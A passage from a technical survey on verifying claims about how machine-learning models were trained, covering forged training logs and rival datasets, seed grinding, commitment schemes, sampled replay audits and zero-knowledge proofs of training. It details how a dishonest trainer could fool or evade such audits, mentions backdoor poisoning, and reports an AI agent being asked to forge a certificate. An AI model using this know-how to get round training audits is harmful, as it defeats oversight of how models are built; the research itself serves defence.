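3. Therefore the trainer used the logged minibatch.

The replay establishes the first statement and the test establishes the second, whoever the adversary is. The conclusion follows only if the trainer used some minibatch from D. This is true in Baluta's game because the verifier runs the training, but it is an assumption against a pre-deployment adversary.

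The test can't check this assumption. Its inputs are the starting checkpoint, D, the loss function and the precision, so it gives the same result whether the trainer used D, D′ or no data. Even a checkpoint from somebody else's model could pass if the two models had the same architecture.

Suppose D contains the three examples that Baluta uses to illustrate the test, with gradients (1, 2, 3.75), (−2, 1.25, 2) and (0.25, 2, 1). The checkpoint passes. According to the log, the trainer used the first two, whose gradients sum to (−1, 3.25, 5.75). The trainer actually used two photographs from outside D, with gradients (−0.5, 1.25, 3) and (−0.5, 2, 2.75), which have the same sum. The log replays exactly, and the verifier wrongly clears the trainer.

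The settings can differ too. If the real run had learning rate γ′, batch size k′ and gradients h_j, it would agree with the declared run at this step whenever:

(γ/k) Σ g_i = (γ′/k′) Σ h_j

At half the declared learning rate, for example, the gradients of the two photographs would have to sum to (−2, 6.5, 11.5).

In the repudiation game, the claimant supplies the disputed record, so the verifier can add it to the table to expose a rival minibatch. But D′ may differ from D in every example, and a photographer can supply only her own picture. If the rival minibatch also needs a second photograph that nobody has disclosed, a table containing D and her picture can still have full rank. The verifier also cannot add every possible image, because the table must not have more columns than the model has parameters.

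### Padding the dataset

A pre-deployment adversary can also choose D so that the test never passes. Duplicate records have this effect, as does having more examples than the model has parameters. For LeNet5, adding 1,707 images to MNIST's 60,000 would be enough, and these could be ordinary handwritten digits that would not look suspicious.

Padding prevents the verifier from getting a proof, but it doesn't produce a false one. The verifier knows the result is inconclusive. It can't treat this as evidence of cheating, because honest datasets often contain duplicates or have more examples than the model has parameters. A rival dataset is more dangerous because the verifier gets a valid proof about the wrong data.

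Removing duplicates is harder than comparing files, since two different files can be identical by the time they reach the model. Many trainers shrink images before using them. Suppose the declared program reduces pictures from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. It discards 15 of every 16 pixels, so the adversary can set those to anything. The adversary could copy the kept pixels from the photographer's picture and take the rest from a landscape. The file would look like a speckled landscape, but its gradient would equal the photographer's picture's at every checkpoint.

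This is an exact rival dataset with valid pixels and ordinary labels. D contains the landscape, D′ contains the photograph, and both give the same checkpoints throughout the run. D can still pass the LSB test because it contains only one of the two images. A verifier can defeat the trick by inspecting the data after the program has processed it. It is harder to determine whether a rival dataset can exist whose examples still differ from D's after processing.

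### Exact matches with invented images

Suliman and colleagues studied this question one step at a time for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Their results depend on the size of the minibatch and on what the replacement may contain.

| Minibatch | Permitted replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One example | Any numbers as pixels, one class as the label | Proved: no exact match |
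| Several examples | Any numbers as pixels, original labels | Proved: infinitely many matches if the first layer is narrow enough |
| Several examples, one-layer network | Any numbers as pixels and labels | Proved: infinitely many matches if the minibatch is large enough |
| Several examples | Valid pixels, one class per label | Conjectured: no feasible way to find a match |

If a gradient is computed on a single example, it can be used to recover the input. Each first-layer neuron has an error signal, which equals the gradient of its bias. The gradient of each of its weights is that signal times the corresponding input value, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input. If the bias gradient is 2 and the weight gradients are 6 and 4, the input is (3, 2). This requires at least one first-layer neuron with a nonzero error signal. It fails in a ReLU network for images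 that activate no first-layer neuron, and any two such images with the same label have identical gradients.

With several examples, the update depends only on sums, which leaves room for changes that cancel out. The adversary can alter the images without affecting any gradient if it meets two conditions:

- The change to each image leaves the input to every first-layer neuron the same. All later outputs and error signals then stay the same too.
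- The changes, each multiplied by the error signal for its image, sum to zero for every first-layer neuron.

Suppose a single neuron adds up the two pixels of an image, and a minibatch contains the images (100, 50) and (30, 80), each with an error signal of 1. If (101, 49) and (29, 81) replace them, the neuron's sums are still 150 and 110, and the images still add up to (130, 130), so every gradient is unchanged.

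Both conditions are linear equations in the pixel changes. For b images of d pixels and a first layer of h neurons, there are d × b unknowns and h × (d + b) equations. If the unknowns outnumber the equations, there are infinitely many solutions. A minibatch of 32 MNIST images and a layer of 8 neurons give 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. Suliman and colleagues constructed a forgery for this case with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

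The unknowns outnumber the equations only for some hyperparameters, so it matters who chooses them. With 100 neurons in the first layer, a minibatch needs at least 115 MNIST images. If the layer has as many neurons as each image has pixels, no minibatch is large enough. A pre-deployment adversary can choose a narrow layer and a large minibatch before training.

For one-layer networks, the adversary can change the labels as well. It chooses the error signals first, solves for images that give the required gradient, and then sets the labels to produce those error signals. With ten classes, ten images are always enough. Suliman and colleagues' forgeries made this way also had errors of about 10⁻⁷, five orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier attacks.

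### Valid pixels and labels

A verifier could mistake errors this small for hardware noise, but it would still reject the forged images because their pixels are not whole numbers from 0 to 255. Whole numbers worked in the two-pixel example because both of the neuron's weights were 1. If the weights were 0.731 and 0.416, the smallest whole-number change that left the neuron's input the same would add 416 to one pixel and subtract 731 from the other, but a valid pixel can change by at most 255. The forged labels can also be invalid, since the method may produce a label that is 70% one class and 30% another, or one with negative entries.

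The verifier therefore has to decide what counts as valid data. Otherwise, a pre-deployment adversary could declare a dataset of rescaled images stored as decimals, which would allow fractional pixel values. It could also declare labels that spread probability over several classes, as is common when one model learns from another's predictions.

Real images have many more pixels, and small changes to hundreds of them might cancel out exactly. Finding such changes requires a small whole-number solution to a large system of equations, which resembles the lattice problem Baluta encountered. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for solving it.

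They also tried brute force on images of four pixels with three classes. For each of 14 combinations of batch size and permitted pixel values, they compared one minibatch's gradient with the gradient of every other possible minibatch. The largest search covered 7,556,328 minibatches, and none of the searches found a match. This is weak evidence about realistic training, because a chance match was unlikely. Even in the smaller of the two models they tested, a gradient has at least 12 entries and can take far more values than there were minibatches to try.

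Large minibatches reverse that comparison, because valid minibatches then outnumber possible checkpoints. There are about 2^6,267,000 valid minibatches of 1,000 images the size of MNIST's. If LeNet5 stores its 61,706 parameters as 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^3,949,184 possible next checkpoints. Many valid minibatches must therefore lead to the same checkpoint, just as hash functions must have collisions. All but a vanishing fraction of these minibatches have an exact forgery.

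But nearly all of those minibatches contain only images that look like random noise, so the count doesn't prove that a minibatch of real digits has a forgery, or that any forgery would look like digits. For minibatches of 64, there are only about 2^401,000 possible minibatches, too few to guarantee a match. Exact forgeries with valid pixels certainly exist in some settings, and the conjecture is about whether anybody can find them.

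### Why rarity does not stop a search

The bound in *The Measure of Deception* on the volume of matching data, ε^((d−r)/2), covers data points with d values whose gradients may barely respond in r directions. Its exponent comes from dividing the space of possible data into small balls:

1. In at least d − r directions, moving the data point changes its gradient at no less than some fixed rate.
2. Inside a ball of radius proportional to √ε, matching points can therefore spread over a distance of only about ε in each of those directions. They can spread over about √ε in the other r.
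3. The matching volume in each ball is then at most proportional to ε^(d−r) × ε^(r/2), or ε^(d−r/2).
4. Covering the whole space takes a number of balls proportional to ε^(−d/2). Multiplying the two gives ε^((d−r)/2).

The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and r to be less than d throughout the region. A pre-deployment adversary can affect both r and the tightness of the bound. A model that ignores some pixels has a higher r. If each data point has more values than the model has parameters, r is at least the difference. Larger minibatches also loosen the bound, because each record has less influence on the average. If d − r is 10 and only one record needs replacing, a minibatch four times larger makes the bound 1,024 times weaker.

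The bound also contains a constant that grows quickly with d. For images with 784 pixels, even in the best case, where r is zero, the bound exceeds the volume of the entire data space until ε is more than 3,000 times smaller than the largest tolerance the theorem allows. The exponent describes how fast the volume shrinks at very small tolerances, but it doesn't guarantee that the volume is small at the tolerance a verifier uses.

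A tiny volume of matching records limits only an adversary who searches at random. If a random record has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, 400 attempts have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An adversary who solves equations avoids those odds. A random real number has zero probability of being √2, but anyone can find √2 by solving x² = 2. An adversary can likewise calculate the invented matches in linear regression directly, even though *The Measure of Deception* proves that they have zero volume.

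The volume bound alone also does not prove the paper's claim that forged data would look statistically odd. The pair (101, 49) and (29, 81) matches the original images exactly, and nobody would notice a difference of one grey level. A test for unusual data also needs a baseline of normal data. If the adversary supplied the whole dataset, the verifier has to get that baseline from somewhere else.

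### The open question

Papers published since Baluta raised the question in 2023 still treat forgery as a serious objection, but they don't settle whether a forgery can match the real parameters exactly. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that an owner could present a false history whose parameters are identical to those of the real run. They rely on Thudi and colleagues, whose existence theorem covers only tolerances above zero.

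Alkhatib and colleagues propose certifying a model's behaviour rather than how it was made, for example by limiting how often it may reveal private information. That could protect someone whose main concern is a leak, but it wouldn't help a photographer who wants to know whether a company used her picture.

A result about a related problem shows what a stronger guarantee might look like. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, asked when a model's final parameters determine its training data, with no log at all. They studied two-layer classifiers trained for so long that the parameters depend only on the examples closest to the boundary between classes. The answer depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input:

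- If the function is linear, the parameters determine only a weighted sum of the examples. The records (3, 1) and (1, 3) could then be exchanged for (4, 0) and (0, 4).
- If it squares its input, the parameters determine only a matrix of sums of products, which different datasets can share.
- If it raises its input to the third power or higher, the parameters almost always determine every boundary example exactly. This requires a wide enough network and examples that are linearly independent and of equal length.

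In the third case, any other dataset that meets the same conditions must contain the same boundary examples, a kind of guarantee the LSB test lacks. But this guarantee applies to few real models. With a cubic activation and MNIST-sized images, the network would need at least 307,720 neurons. Examples far from the boundary have no effect on the final parameters, so a trainer could still replace them. A pre-deployment adversary could also avoid the guarantee by choosing a linear or squared activation.

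For ordinary networks, nobody has shown how to construct two realistic datasets that still differ after preprocessing but produce the same checkpoints through an entire run, or proved that such a pair can't exist. An invented image that works in one epoch will usually fail in the next, so an adversary whose real run had ten epochs might instead declare one epoch on a dataset ten times larger. For LeNet5 with minibatches of 64, the adversary would then need exact matches at thousands of steps instead of ten.

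## Fixing the dataset, settings and random seed before training

A pre-deployment adversary gets its advantage from choices made during setup, so one defence is to remove those choices. Before the first update, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the dataset and hyperparameters. An agreed rule then produces a random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. If the trainer later declares a different dataset, its fingerprint won't match the published one.

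### Committing to the setup

A published fingerprint of this kind is called a commitment. Trainers can make one with a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. *zkUnlearner* lists two properties that a commitment must have: binding, which means the trainer cannot later present different data that fits it, and hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash of a photograph is not hiding, because anyone with a copy of the photograph could hash it and compare the results. To prevent this, the trainer adds a secret random number to the data before hashing.

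To fix a whole dataset, trainers can use a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. With 1,024 records, this takes ten rounds. The trainer can later prove that a record belongs to the dataset by revealing it and ten hashes, without showing the other records.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The trainer fixes the dataset, in the form the model will receive, and publishes its Merkle root.
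2. The trainer publishes the hash of a manifest that lists the hyperparameters, the number of steps, the number format and the processor type.
3. The agreed rule produces the seed.
4. A public random number generator expands the seed into the initial parameters, the data order for every epoch and any other random numbers that training needs. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons at each step.
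5. The trainer trains the model and logs the checkpoints.
6. The verifier recomputes the fingerprints, the seed, the initial parameters and the data order, and rejects the log if any of them differs.

The verifier also needs a replay, or hardware that attests to the computation, to know that the trainer followed the declared setup.

This order of events prevents an adversary from using the tailored records it could calculate for linear regression. To construct one, the adversary had to know the parameters at the step where it would use the record, but here it must commit to every record before it knows any checkpoint.

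### A seed computed from the dataset

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute the seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The last part, s_rand, is a 32-bit number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

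Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed. Suppose a company trained on a photographer's picture and wants to declare the same dataset without it. Removing the picture changes the seed, so the declared run would start from different parameters and use the remaining examples in a different order, and the old checkpoints would not match it. A company that trained with an ordinary seed also has no practical way to later find a dataset whose hash gives the initial parameters it used. A match is therefore strong evidence, even without a timestamp, that the dataset existed before the run began.

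The company could instead look for a new seed whose training run ends at the same final parameters. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is very hard for most neural networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the model's outputs. The 120 neurons in LeNet5's largest layer can be arranged in about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways. Rearranging the neurons before training rearranges them the same way in the final model, and a random draw is equally likely to give any of these starting arrangements. If the rearranged final models are far apart, a random start has almost no chance of ending near a particular one.

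The argument fails for models such as linear regression, whose loss has a single lowest point that every run approaches. It also fails for some contrived datasets that can lead every run to the same parameters, such as one whose labels are all zero. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions keep the final models far enough apart.

Their scheme also assumes that nobody can construct examples that produce a chosen gradient regardless of the model's parameters. They knew of no way to do this, but the mirrored records from linear regression would defeat the scheme. A trainer could commit to the mirrored records, compute the seed from them and secretly train on the originals.

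The scheme needs the whole dataset in advance. If data arrives in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, in which the model's own actions generate the data. They also warn that their checks can miss a few undeclared examples added to a training run, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations.

### A seed from a blockchain

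A blockchain is a public record to which a network of computers adds one block of entries at a time. The Bitcoin blockchain pays participants for solving puzzles that have no other use. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding them for training models instead. Each task specifies the dataset, architecture, loss function, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and initialisation method. The random seed is a hash of the previous block and the trainer's identity.

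Nobody knows the seed until that block exists. A participant who submits a task for which they already have a trained model gains nothing, because the earlier run's seed and checkpoints don't match the new one's. Including the trainer's identity in the hash also protects honest trainers, since a rival who copies their log has a different identity and therefore a different seed, so the copied log fails.

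Zhao and colleagues designed this system for participants who want to make money. It aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than to prevent every attack, so it might not deter a company that has more at stake than the cost of training. Whoever submits the task also chooses the dataset and settings. The seed stops that party from reusing an old run, but it doesn't restrict what the dataset contains.

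### Public randomness and the number of candidate minibatches

In *zkUnlearner*, the data owners commit to their own datasets, and each owner signs the commitment that records which of their data to delete. This limits what the trainer can add. To stop the trainer from choosing minibatches that suit it, *zkUnlearner* draws them with a verifiable random function. The trainer combines a secret key with an input string to get a random-looking number and a proof, and anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check that the trainer computed the number correctly.

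The trainer divides the drawn number and uses the remainder to select an example, drawing again if that example is already in the minibatch. The published formula divides by one less than the number of examples, so one example could never be selected. Dividing by the number of examples avoids this.

The security argument depends on how many minibatches the trainer can try. Suppose 1,024 examples remain after the deletion and each minibatch contains 64. A trainer who chooses freely has C(1024, 64), or about 4.8 × 10¹⁰², possible minibatches. If public randomness divides the examples into minibatches, there are only 1,024/64 = 16 per epoch. If the randomness also assigns each minibatch to a step, a trainer who wants to keep an old checkpoint has only one candidate minibatch for each step.

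Let p be the probability that a random minibatch gives an update close enough to one that includes the deleted data. The probability that at least one of N candidates works is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. The benefit of having fewer candidates depends heavily on p:

| Chance that one minibatch works | Chance with 16 candidates | Chance with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.998% | practically certain |
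| 1 in 100 | 15% | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10¹¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | about 1 in 20 million |

The theorem in *zkUnlearner* states that public randomness "tremendously" reduces the probability of a successful forgery, including an approximate one. This claim compares the last two columns but gives no value for p. *zkUnlearner* acknowledges that it is harder to prove p negligible for approximate forgery, because p depends on the model, the data and the permitted error, and leaves the problem to future research. A verifier with a loose tolerance could be in the first row, where 16 candidates are more than enough. The formula also treats the candidates as independent, although freely chosen minibatches share many examples.

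If a checkpoint passes Baluta's test, p is already zero for exact forgery from the tested dataset, so public randomness is most useful where the test is inconclusive or the verifier accepts small errors.

Random selection doesn't help against near copies. If the dataset contains an almost identical version of a deleted picture, each epoch will use that version whatever the order, and much of the picture's influence will remain. *zkUnlearner* proposes that the trainer prove, for every example in a minibatch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to that of the deleted record. Deciding what to do with the flagged examples is harder, because they may belong to other people who want the model to use them, and a malicious owner could request deletions to force out legitimate data.

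### Trying many seeds before committing

A fixed rule gives only one seed for each setup, but a trainer may be able to privately compute the seeds for many setups and publish only the setup it likes best. How easily it can do this depends on where the seed comes from.

| Design | What determines the seed | When the trainer can know it | How the trainer might get another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The dataset and a number the trainer picks | As soon as it has a dataset | Pick another number, or change or renumber the data |
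| Zhao and colleagues | The previous block and the trainer's identity | When the block appears | Wait for another block, or register another identity |
| *zkUnlearner* | The trainer's secret key and an input string | As soon as it has both | Register another key, or change the string if the rules allow it |

Cryptographers call such repeated attempts "grinding." *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measures it for a system that proves a language model produced a given output. The verifier checks only a sample of the computation. If the prover's commitment determines the sample, a prover who has faked one part can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses that part. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this would take 1.019 attempts on average, because the sample covered any one part less than 2% of the time.

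A trainer can also use grinding to influence the order of training data. Suppose the trainer has 1,024 examples in minibatches of 64 and wants five particular examples in the last minibatch of the first epoch. About one in 1.2 million random orders does this. The 32-bit number in Choi and colleagues' formula allows about 4.3 billion tries, and the trainer can generate each order without training anything. Those 4.3 billion orders are a negligible share of all possible orders, so the trainer can select a somewhat unusual run but can't design one in detail.

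A trainer can also train a model with each seed and keep the most useful one, though this takes more computation. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained a reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in their seeds. By choosing among these seeds, a trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions. A prediction counted as confident if the model gave either class a probability of at least 55%, so some were close to 50-50. Even so, a lender could keep trying seeds until its model rejected a particular applicant, then truthfully prove that it had followed the declared procedure.

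Training 1,000 small classifiers costs little, but few companies could afford 1,000 full training runs of a large language model. A company could still compare seeds on smaller models or stop unpromising runs early, although the results might not carry over to the full run.

### Ways to limit repeated trials

Tan and colleagues compare several sources of randomness and find a drawback in each. If a verifier supplies the seed, the trainer must train a separate model for every verifier who wants to choose one. A public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at set times, avoids this but makes everyone depend on an outside service. If the seed is a hash of the commitment, the trainer can get a new seed without changing the data by changing the secret random number inside the commitment. Hashing the data itself prevents this, but a trainer who wants to keep the data private then needs a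 computationally intensive proof that the seed and the commitment refer to the same data.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) offer two of these options. In their system, ZkAudit, the trainer first commits to every example and publishes the commitments in sorted order. A public source of randomness then sets the training order. If no such source is available, the Merkle root of the commitments can serve as the seed. Sorting stops the trainer from getting new seeds by renumbering the examples, but using the Merkle root is still open to the attack that Tan and colleagues describe.

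A beacon gives the strongest protection if its number appears after the trainer has published the commitment. The trainer then gets one seed per commitment. It can still abandon a run it dislikes and commit again, so the verifier needs a permanent list of attempts to distinguish a model produced after one commitment from a model produced after 40. The list is useful only if the trainer can't spread its attempts over many identities.

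In Nguyen and colleagues' system, scientists post a blueprint with the dataset, architecture, hyperparameters and procedure before the run they want verified, and a public ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict. Scientists may experiment freely before posting, and the ledger does not record those experiments. Nguyen and colleagues allow this because people rarely know which settings will work until they have tried some. If scientists had to commit at the beginning, they would have to guess the settings or describe them too vaguely to guarantee anything.

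This freedom lets a trainer select for the result it wants even when the final seed comes from a beacon. The trainer could test 50 datasets in private, find one that produces the desired bias under nearly any seed, and commit only to that one. The beacon would stop the trainer from choosing a favorable seed, but would be unlikely to prevent the bias.

Tan and colleagues avoid the seed altogether by checking the finished model. Their method applies when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² for large parameters. The dataset then determines a single best model w*, and the distance of the trained model w from it is at most:

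‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

If λ is 0.25 and the gradient over the whole dataset has length 0.001, the model is within 0.004 of the best one. The trainer can prove this bound without revealing the seed, and the bound leaves little room for the seed to bias the model. But the guarantee does not cover the usual training of deep networks, whose losses are not convex. It also takes the dataset as given, and models trained with and without one photograph might both pass.

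*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The trainer commits to the finished model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof can support a claim about how a model performs, but a photographer who wants to know whether a company used her picture would still need evidence about the training data.

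### Settings and data that were bad from the start

A commitment to the hyperparameters stops the trainer from declaring a different learning rate later, but the trainer can still choose a narrow first layer and large minibatches, which make exact matches with invented images easier, or a noisy number format, which is allowed a wider tolerance. The verifier can limit these choices by publishing permitted ranges before the trainer commits.

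Even within reasonable ranges, ten learning rates, five batch sizes and four network widths make 200 setups that an honest trainer might choose. Choi and colleagues' formula hashes only the data and the trainer's number, so a trainer could test all 200 with the same seed. Adding the settings to the hash would give each setup its own seed, but the trainer would then have 200 extra chances at a favorable seed. A seed issued after the commitment avoids both problems, although the trainer can still pick the setup that did best in its private tests.

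Bad data is harder to exclude. A commitment proves that the dataset has not changed since the trainer published the fingerprint, but not that the trainer chose the dataset honestly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which somebody manipulates the training examples. Every fingerprint would match even if a trainer added a backdoor pattern and false labels to thousands of images, committed to them, waited for a public seed and trained exactly as declared.

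A commitment would also match if it covered the speckled landscape, which shrinks to the photographer's picture during preprocessing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes the preprocessing in the commitment so that the trainer cannot change that step later, but somebody still has to inspect the processed images.

The commitment does preserve the evidence for such an inspection. In ZkAudit, an outsider can ask the trainer to run a chosen test on the committed dataset, such as a search for copies of a copyrighted picture, and prove the result without revealing the data. If investigators learn of a new backdoor pattern two years later, they can search for it in the same dataset, provided the trainer has kept the data. Each test finds only what it is designed to detect, so a search for exact copies would miss a picture the trainer had cropped.

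Another approach is to let someone other than the trainer decide which data is acceptable. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, a bank publishes a commitment to its authorised records before training starts. The trainer then proves that every example it used is on the bank's list, without showing the auditor the records. The thesis applies this to linear and logistic regression. The proof is only as reliable as the bank's list, but it prevents the trainer from inventing records or adding its own. A photo agency could publish a similar list of the pictures it licenses. For pictures collected from the web, someone would first have to find out who owns each one and whether the owner agreed to its use.

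## Checking that the declared training run took place

A trainer can commit to one dataset and then train on another. For example, it could publish the fingerprint of a dataset that omits the photographer's picture, receive a public seed, and train on the picture anyway. A full replay would normally expose this, but it takes as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the run with less work, such as having a verifier replay a random sample of the steps or having the trainer produce a cryptographic proof of the whole computation.

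### Auditing a contractor after the run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The customer specifies the setup, and the provider might cheat.

1. The customer publishes the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting model, along with the training rules, seeds, data order and learning rates.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps. It then publishes commitments to the saved states and the final model.
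3. A public random number that appears afterwards selects the stretches to audit.
4. A committee replays those stretches from the saved states.

The provider can't train only the audited stretches honestly, because it doesn't know which ones they are until it has committed. It also can't invent a convenient starting point for one stretch, because the same saved state has to be the end point of the previous stretch.

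To allow for differences between processors, the committee compares the gradient at the provider's saved endpoint with the gradient at the replayed endpoint, using the same minibatch for both. Gradients show how much a change in the parameters matters to the loss. For example, if the loss is ½(100a² + b²), changing a by 0.01 changes the gradient by 1, while changing b by 0.01 changes it by only 0.01. The distance between parameters would be the same in both cases.

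A single average could hide a large change in a few gradient entries, so the committee compares the whole spread of differences with limits measured in honest runs. Using limits from 100 honest steps, the committee wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. For the attack tests, Su and colleagues made the limits three times wider.

The tests covered four ways to cut corners or tamper with training: leaving out a tenth of each minibatch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. For the language models, the altered input differed from the original by a single token. The attacks affected 200 of 1,000 stretches of training, and the check rejected all 200 and none of the honest ones.

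Another test used an attacker who knows the limits. The attacker adds a small extra gradient that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and searches for the strongest push that still passes the check. The targets were 100 predictions that the model had only narrowly got right. With no check, the attack changed 86% of them in Qwen3-4B, a language model, and all of them in two classifiers. Under OVIG's limits, it changed none.

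The same attack often evaded a version of proof-of-learning's distance check. The attack changed every targeted prediction in Qwen3-4B when saved states were 2,000 steps apart. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal such tampering. In a separate experiment, changing ten chosen predictions lowered an image classifier's accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

These detection rates apply only to stretches that the committee replays. A run of a million steps with states saved every 2,000 has 500 stretches, and a 5% audit covers 25 of them. A provider who cheats in one stretch escapes detection 95% of the time, and one who cheats in ten escapes about 60% of the time. Su and colleagues estimate that verification at this audit rate adds 14.3% to the computation. Saving fewer states reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

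To discourage cheats who might escape, the provider pays a deposit that it loses if any audited stretch fails. Honest training is the better choice financially if:

deposit > [saving + (1 − p)V] / (p − f) − payment

Here p is the chance of catching a cheating provider, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one, V is the provider's private gain from cheating, and the saving is the training cost that cheating avoids. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for their example. But if cheating were worth $1 million, with p at 5% and f at 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $21 million.

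The audit also depends on an honest majority in the committee and on honest measurement of the limits. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state, such as the running averages of past gradients that many trainers use to adjust each step. A change that barely affects the gradient on the checking minibatch could pass the audit.

The provider has less freedom than a pre-deployment adversary because the customer chose the dataset and settings. If the customer is dishonest, a successful audit shows only that the provider followed the customer's instructions. A company that trains its own model is both customer and provider, so OVIG could show that the company departed from its published plan, but not that the plan was harmful.

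### Checking random steps during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma let the trainer write the setup and run the training. A checking program on the trainer's machine records what happens at every step:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's state and the minibatch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and optimizer state.
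3. It uses these records and a secret key to decide at random whether to replay the step. In the main experiments, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared update on the original inputs. It compares the results and records one randomly chosen parameter from both versions.

The trainer has to commit to the result of each step before learning whether the program will replay it. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so the trainer cannot later replace a record without breaking the chain. The verifier also counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could restart until the program happened to replay none of the altered steps.

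If the checks are independent and a replay always detects an alteration, the probability of catching a trainer who alters s steps is 1 − 0.99^s.

| Altered steps | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 459 | 99% |

This check protects well against large changes to the training data, but it gives the photographer little protection. If the trainer secretly used her picture once in each of ten epochs, the check would miss it about 90% of the time. Replaying 10% of steps would raise the chance of catching it to 65%, but would take more computation.

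The formula also relies on more than Liu and Sharma prove. To save time, the program fingerprints only certain combinations of the parameters, and different parameters can give the same combinations. For example, if it kept only the sum of each row in a table, changing a row from (2, 3, 5) to (3, 2, 5) would leave the fingerprint unchanged. If the program keeps l random combinations per row, a change that goes undetected has to affect at least l + 1 numbers in that row.

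The replay can detect a change that does not affect the fingerprint only if the one parameter it records is among those changed. If a model has 2.02 billion parameters and the program keeps 20 combinations per row, such a change could affect only 21 parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of catching it would be about one in ten billion per altered step, far below the 1% in the formula.

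This worst case is harder to achieve than it sounds because the replay also compares the optimizer's entire state. If the optimizer keeps running averages, using undeclared data would normally change that state, so the trainer would have to leave the declared averages in place and alter only the parameters. Liu and Sharma tried to find hidden changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts. The fingerprint detected every altered model they reported.

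In other tests, they replaced, added or removed training sequences. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always caught changes as large as those that earlier researchers had used to poison models. The detection rates closely matched the predictions. Choi and colleagues' method was much less reliable at finding added data. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

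The certificate can also help show whether a particular text was in the data. The program records a hash of every short run of consecutive tokens. A novelist could compute the hashes of a passage from her book and look for them in the certificate without seeing the rest of the dataset. If the certificate is genuine and contains no match, the trainer did not use that exact passage in the recorded steps, though it could still have used a reworded version.

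A trainer might instead try to hide data inside the training program. The system compiles each update into a self-contained program and measures its size, so a verifier can reject any program large enough to contain a dataset. A strict size limit would also rule out a loss function that contains a complete target model, unless the model were very small.

The weakest point is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. The security proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the trainer has not tampered with the program, but the version used for the reported speeds relies on obfuscated code and is secure only if the trainer cannot copy or alter it. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. One failed attempt is weak evidence of security, and they acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional security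 audit.

*Training Witnesses* doesn't prevent someone from training privately on the photograph and declaring the result as the initial parameters, either. It makes no guarantee about where those parameters came from, partly because the system has to support fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer proves that a declared algorithm turns a committed dataset into a committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a method based on decision trees, defines three requirements:

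- An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof.
- Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that the algorithm turns into the model.
- The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond their commitments.

To make such a proof, the trainer expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Much of training is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common way to check such sums, called sumcheck. For a sum of 1,024 terms, the verifier sends ten random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. A false sum is extremely unlikely to pass all ten rounds. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

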